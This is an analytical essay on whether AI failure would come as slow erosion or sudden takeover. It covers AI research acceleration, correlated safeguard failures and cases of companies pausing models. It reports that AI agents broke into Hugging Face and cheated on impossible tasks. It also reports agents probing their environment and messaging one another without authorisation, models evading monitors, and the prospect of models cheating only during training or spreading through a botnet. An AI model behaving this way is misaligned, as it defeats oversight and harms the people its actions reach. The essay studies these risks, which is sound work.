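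OpenAI also built the test around an attack it had already studied, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, then used the failures to build new tests.

Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on that episode in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, argued that this approach can work if developers find the underlying problem. If they only patch each new failure, he wrote, "you are sitting on a time bomb." Clarke and Martin had the same worry about fixes that work until AI becomes very capable.

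Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always stop it. Greenblatt points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. He suspects that Anthropic had been trying to lower this rate.

### Whether AI improves fastest at what people can measure

Part I of Christiano's 2019 account assumes that AI improves fastest at goals with clear feedback. The Hugging Face investigation happened to use AI for tasks both with and without clear feedback. The agents were very good at hacking, where they could see at once whether an attack worked, and they combined several previously unknown security flaws.

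The investigators then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to explain what the agents had done, a task whose results are much harder to check. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often failed to highlight the most important findings, and tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was studying. Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes.

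This fits Christiano's assumption, but the comparison is rough. Different models did most of the hacking, and they had days to try different approaches. The investigators also said they couldn't have done their work in the time available without AI. A system can be worse than a good researcher at an open-ended task and still be very useful because it is much faster.

Greenblatt had a similar experience with Claude. He thinks AI is improving faster at making its work look good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. Even his combination of instructions and AI reviews solved only about 80% of one problem and about half of another.

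Greenblatt's account of these faults is an impression rather than a measurement, and some of them are already becoming less common. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished much less often than Opus 4.5, although Greenblatt thinks this was mostly because it could handle more text at once. In April 2026 he estimated a 70% chance that the faults would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone.

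He expects similar faults to last longer in work that even experts struggle to judge. A company soon hears from its customers if its coding agent writes programs that don't run, but it may never find out that an agent's research plan was poor. Alignment research is often this hard to judge. Shulman and Davidson expect AI to help with it, but Greenblatt fears that companies will get a huge amount of safety research that looks better than it is.

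### Part I or Part II?

Current agents look more like Part I of Christiano's account than Part II. They mostly pursue scores and the appearance of success, and Greenblatt doesn't think the models he used were deliberately sabotaging his work. A coding agent that skips a test is a small example of the first step in Part I. The full scenario goes much further, since it requires proxies to shape whole institutions until people can't correct them.

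There are also reasons to doubt that Part II's influence-seeking systems will appear by default. *Monday AI Radar 22* describes Harry Law's explanation of "alignment by default", the idea that models learn human values from the immense amount of human writing they are trained on. This makes training less likely to produce an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips.

In the discussion of *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, a commenter replied that an AI could pursue power without thinking about power in general, just as a chess program can play an endgame well without having the concept of an endgame. The behavior of the Hugging Face agents gives this reply some support, because most of them joined the attack even though they understood human ethics well enough to question it.

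People can also still read much of the models' reasoning. OpenAI found that its latest monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But this advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* warns that Astra-class models could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, such as when testers tell them to. This evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text.

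Greenblatt would be much more worried about hidden scheming if models started to think in a form that people can't read, or to share a memory that people can't inspect. He expects at least one of these to happen before AI fully automates AI research.

Most agents also exist only briefly, which makes long plans difficult, but a project can outlast the agents that began it if they leave good notes. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and much more time left, and that second agent organised hundreds of others. After 13 July, a later group found the board and copied some of its methods.

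Even if current systems behave as Part I describes, training could still turn proxy gaming into influence-seeking. Greenblatt argues that training often rewards cheating, while companies choose training methods whose models behave well for customers. A model could satisfy both pressures by learning to cheat only during training. A schemer could also do so by cheating when that helps it survive training and behaving well afterwards to gain trust.

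OpenAI has found evidence for the first part of this argument. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and sent one another unauthorised messages, and training rewarded some of the probing. The second part is much harder to test, because a model that schemed successfully would look like one that had stopped cheating.

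## Whether there is time for erosion and whether a break could be reversed

Whether a slow-then-sudden failure happens depends only partly on what AI systems are trying to do. It also requires enough time for people to become dependent on AI, and very fast progress might not allow that.

Suppose a bank takes six years to automate its lending. It needs two years to satisfy its regulator, and its loan officers leave over the next four. If an AI system capable of seizing power appears in the second year, the bank still has nearly all its loan officers. If one appears in the eighth year, nobody at the bank can decide on a loan without AI. The likely kind of failure therefore depends on two speeds:

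| | Institutions adopt AI quickly | Institutions adopt AI slowly |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress speeds up sharply | A short erosion, then a break | A mostly sudden takeover |
| AI progress stays fairly steady | A long erosion, perhaps ending in a break | The most time to find and correct problems |

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the speed of progress comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

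Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

| How METR made the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main method | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

The lower figure in the last row could mean that Anthropic had understated its earlier results, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

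METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace hadn't otherwise changed. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

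Anthropic's other figures also show heavy use of AI, but not full automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce about eight times as much code as they used to, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In September 2026, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). None of the work was fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work* (2026).

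### Why doubling progress takes much more than double the work

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that AI must be making individual researchers far more than twice as fast.

AI models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster than before, they have to more than double their pace for overall progress to double. Suppose algorithms used to provide half of all progress, and let *m* be how many times faster they now improve:

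½ × *m* + ½ × 1 = 2

This gives an *m* of 3. If algorithms previously provided two thirds of progress, *m* would be 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple economic model that Cotra uses, experiments and labour matter equally:

progress in algorithms = √(computing power for experiments × labour)

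With the same computing power, researchers must do *m*² times as much work for algorithms to improve *m* times as fast, so improving 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much work. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the multiple of work needed is now about 10. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

These figures depend heavily on the model. If labour mattered more than experiments, for example, the same progress would require a smaller speed-up.

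Cotra's larger worry is that the effect could compound, since better AI would speed up the research that produces the next AI. Her naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. To see how much compounding matters, suppose that at its old pace AI would have needed another ten years to become able to overpower people:

| Pace of progress from now on | Years left |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1.4 times the old pace | 7.1 |
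| Stays at 2 times the old pace | 5.0 |
| Starts at 2 times and doubles every year | 2.2 |
| Starts at 2 times and doubles every six months | 1.5 |

The ten years are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. A pace that stays at twice the old one would leave time for the kind of erosion Christiano and Critch describe. If the pace keeps doubling, the erosion would have to be as short as in *AI 2027*, or there would be almost none. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic removed its analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report.

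### Why institutions might still set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may discover drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They would like to find ways to speed up testing, so they don't treat such delays as fixed.

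They also doubt that AI can yet automate research as a whole. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they asked advanced AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

This is a good reason not to read METR's estimate as a measure of all research. However, much of the work of improving an AI model is easy to verify, because researchers can see whether a change raises the model's scores. AI might therefore greatly speed up that work and still be bad at writing original papers. A wide gap between the two kinds of task would make correction harder, because alignment research is hard to judge.

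Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case on adoption. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people adopt AI in safety-critical work decades after its invention. A hospital that takes ten years to trust an automated diagnosis keeps doctors who can diagnose patients themselves. If most institutions move this slowly, people will be able to recover from AI failures for much longer than the gradual-erosion scenarios assume.

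Slow adoption is less reassuring if AI progress compounds. Caution at hospitals would do little to stop a system that seized power from inside an AI company, and AI companies are automating much faster than hospitals. OpenAI, for instance, expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Human control could erode a long way at a few companies before most people noticed any change in their own lives, which makes a takeover that looks sudden to everyone outside more likely.

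Armed forces could matter even more than AI companies, because people in *AI 2027* lose their last physical advantage once AI runs the weapons and factories. But there is much less public evidence about how far armies and government offices have handed decisions to AI than about Anthropic. It is plausible that institutions set the pace, but people can't verify this in some of the places where it matters most.

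### Models that make the same mistakes

Christiano's 2019 break requires many systems to fail together, and there is some evidence that language models share faults. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 models. When two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If every question had four options and each model picked one of the three wrong ones at random, they would agree about 33% of the time.

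The overlap was largest among the biggest and most accurate models, and it persisted between models from different companies. A customer who buys a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than expected. Suppose a hospital uses one company's model to choose drug doses and another's to review them. If both models have learned the same error, the second approves the wrong dose, and the doctors see that the two models agree.

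This makes it more plausible that automated checks could keep reporting no problems during an erosion phase, and that many systems could malfunction at once. But it is only weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would defect together, since two models can get the same question wrong without sharing a goal.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually respond to unreliable safeguards by using several at once, so that one catches what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether methods for aligning AI would fail under different conditions. Five of the seven methods they compared were:

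- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they rate highly.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, using written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the patterns inside a model that go with something like dishonesty, and change them.

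| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | – |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | May fail | May fail | May fail | – | May fail |
| AI systems collude | – | May fail | May fail | May fail | – |
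| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | – |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | – |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The first three methods need few resources and fit easily into current training, but they share five of the six weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only one condition in the table might defeat both. However, nobody has shown that debate works when training a leading model.

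The two remaining methods avoid most of the weaknesses but require greater sacrifices. One of them, Scientist AI, is a proposal to build systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be less capable than ordinary models for some time, so competing companies would be tempted not to use them. Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory, and it is based on reasoning rather than experiments.

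A small shared weakness can undo most of the benefit of having many safeguards. Suppose a company has ten, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same case is:

0.01^10 = 10^−20

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one common cause, such as a model that can recognise every test. Each safeguard fails in 1% of cases, so the common cause occurs in 0.1% of cases and makes all ten safeguards fail together. The company then has a complete failure about once in every 1,000 cases.

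| Number of safeguards | All fail if independent | All fail with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 1,000 |

With the common cause of failure, the last eight safeguards add almost no protection. A company that ran 10,000 agents would expect about ten to get past every safeguard.

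The company might not notice the problem for a long time. When one safeguard fails, the others still catch the problem about nine times out of ten, and each catch looks like proof that the system works. This makes slow-then-sudden failure more likely, because staff can grow more confident for years without learning anything about the cause that defeats every safeguard at once.

### When people have stepped in

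People stopped or held back powerful AI systems several times in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare reported in October. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, adds that the government then restricted OpenAI's best models too.

So a government can take a leading company's best products off the market, at least for twenty days. That counts against scenarios in which officials are helpless from the start. But this was an easy case because the models had no way to resist and customers had not relied on them for long. Withdrawing a model from customers is also different from stopping its developer from using it internally.

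After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models, including Astra, for two weeks. Mowshowitz reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company improved security and looked for evidence of alignment. OpenAI also began to monitor its agents much more closely, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that by late September OpenAI had paused training for a second time since July.

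This is the clearest case of a warning that led to a costly correction. But Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought OpenAI was simply acting in its own interest, since no company wants to train models that break into its systems. If he is right, companies will correct failures that hurt them and may ignore ones that don't. The erosion in Christiano's 2021 story looks profitable until the end, so a company would have no such reason to pause.

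Anthropic's delay is better evidence that companies can act before they are hurt. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

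In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It is encouraging that so many insiders see the danger, but the tools they asked for don't yet exist.

Companies may also struggle to tell when they have reached a danger point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra likewise thinks Anthropic has passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, though the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. An early-warning threshold is much less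 useful if people spend months arguing about whether they have already crossed it.

### How little time a delay buys

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a speed limit on AI that improves AI, under which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

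In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would achieve. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives, so their results aren't an independent check on the project's estimates.

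| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during those six weeks, and pretraining is only one of the ways its models improve.

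Waiting periods have a limited effect for a similar reason, since researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research faster, and the speed of research doubles every six months. A company using models that are two months old would work at this fraction of full speed:

2^(−2/6) ≈ 79%

With a 14-day wait, the figure is about 95%. Each wait slows the research that produces the next model, so the delays add up over several generations, but the total is still well under a year.

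Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the commercial cost, but for someone who wants more time to solve alignment, the relevant figure is the few days Lifland estimates. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when he ought to stop.

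Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. The voluntary measures so far show that companies can choose caution, which makes successful correction seem more likely, but they hardly change the estimates of people who expect progress to compound.

### Recovery after a failure

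In all these cases, people acted while they still controlled the computers. Nobody has had to take back control from AI systems that could prevent it. The cases are therefore evidence that people hadn't passed a point of no return in 2026, but they aren't evidence that people could recover after passing one.

The outages of November 2026 don't fill this gap. The Associated Press reported that between 11 and 17 November, technical failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and that a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures, and Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage.

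AI may have contributed indirectly to at least one of the outages. Organisations are hurrying to fix security flaws that AI has found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed such fixes for the National Security Agency's outage. The outages show how many people depend on fragile systems, but they weren't AI failures, and the engineers restoring service didn't face an opponent trying to stop them.

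Recovery could become much harder if AI systems spread beyond their developers' computers. OpenAI was able to shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they mostly ran on its machines. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Closing one company's data centres wouldn't stop the botnet. People would have to clean or disconnect machines all over the world, possibly while the agents attacked their tools.

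Institutions could test now whether they can still manage without AI. A hospital or a power company could switch off its AI systems for a week each year, have people do the work, and measure what went wrong. If the results got worse from year to year, the institution would know before an emergency that it was becoming more dependent on AI.
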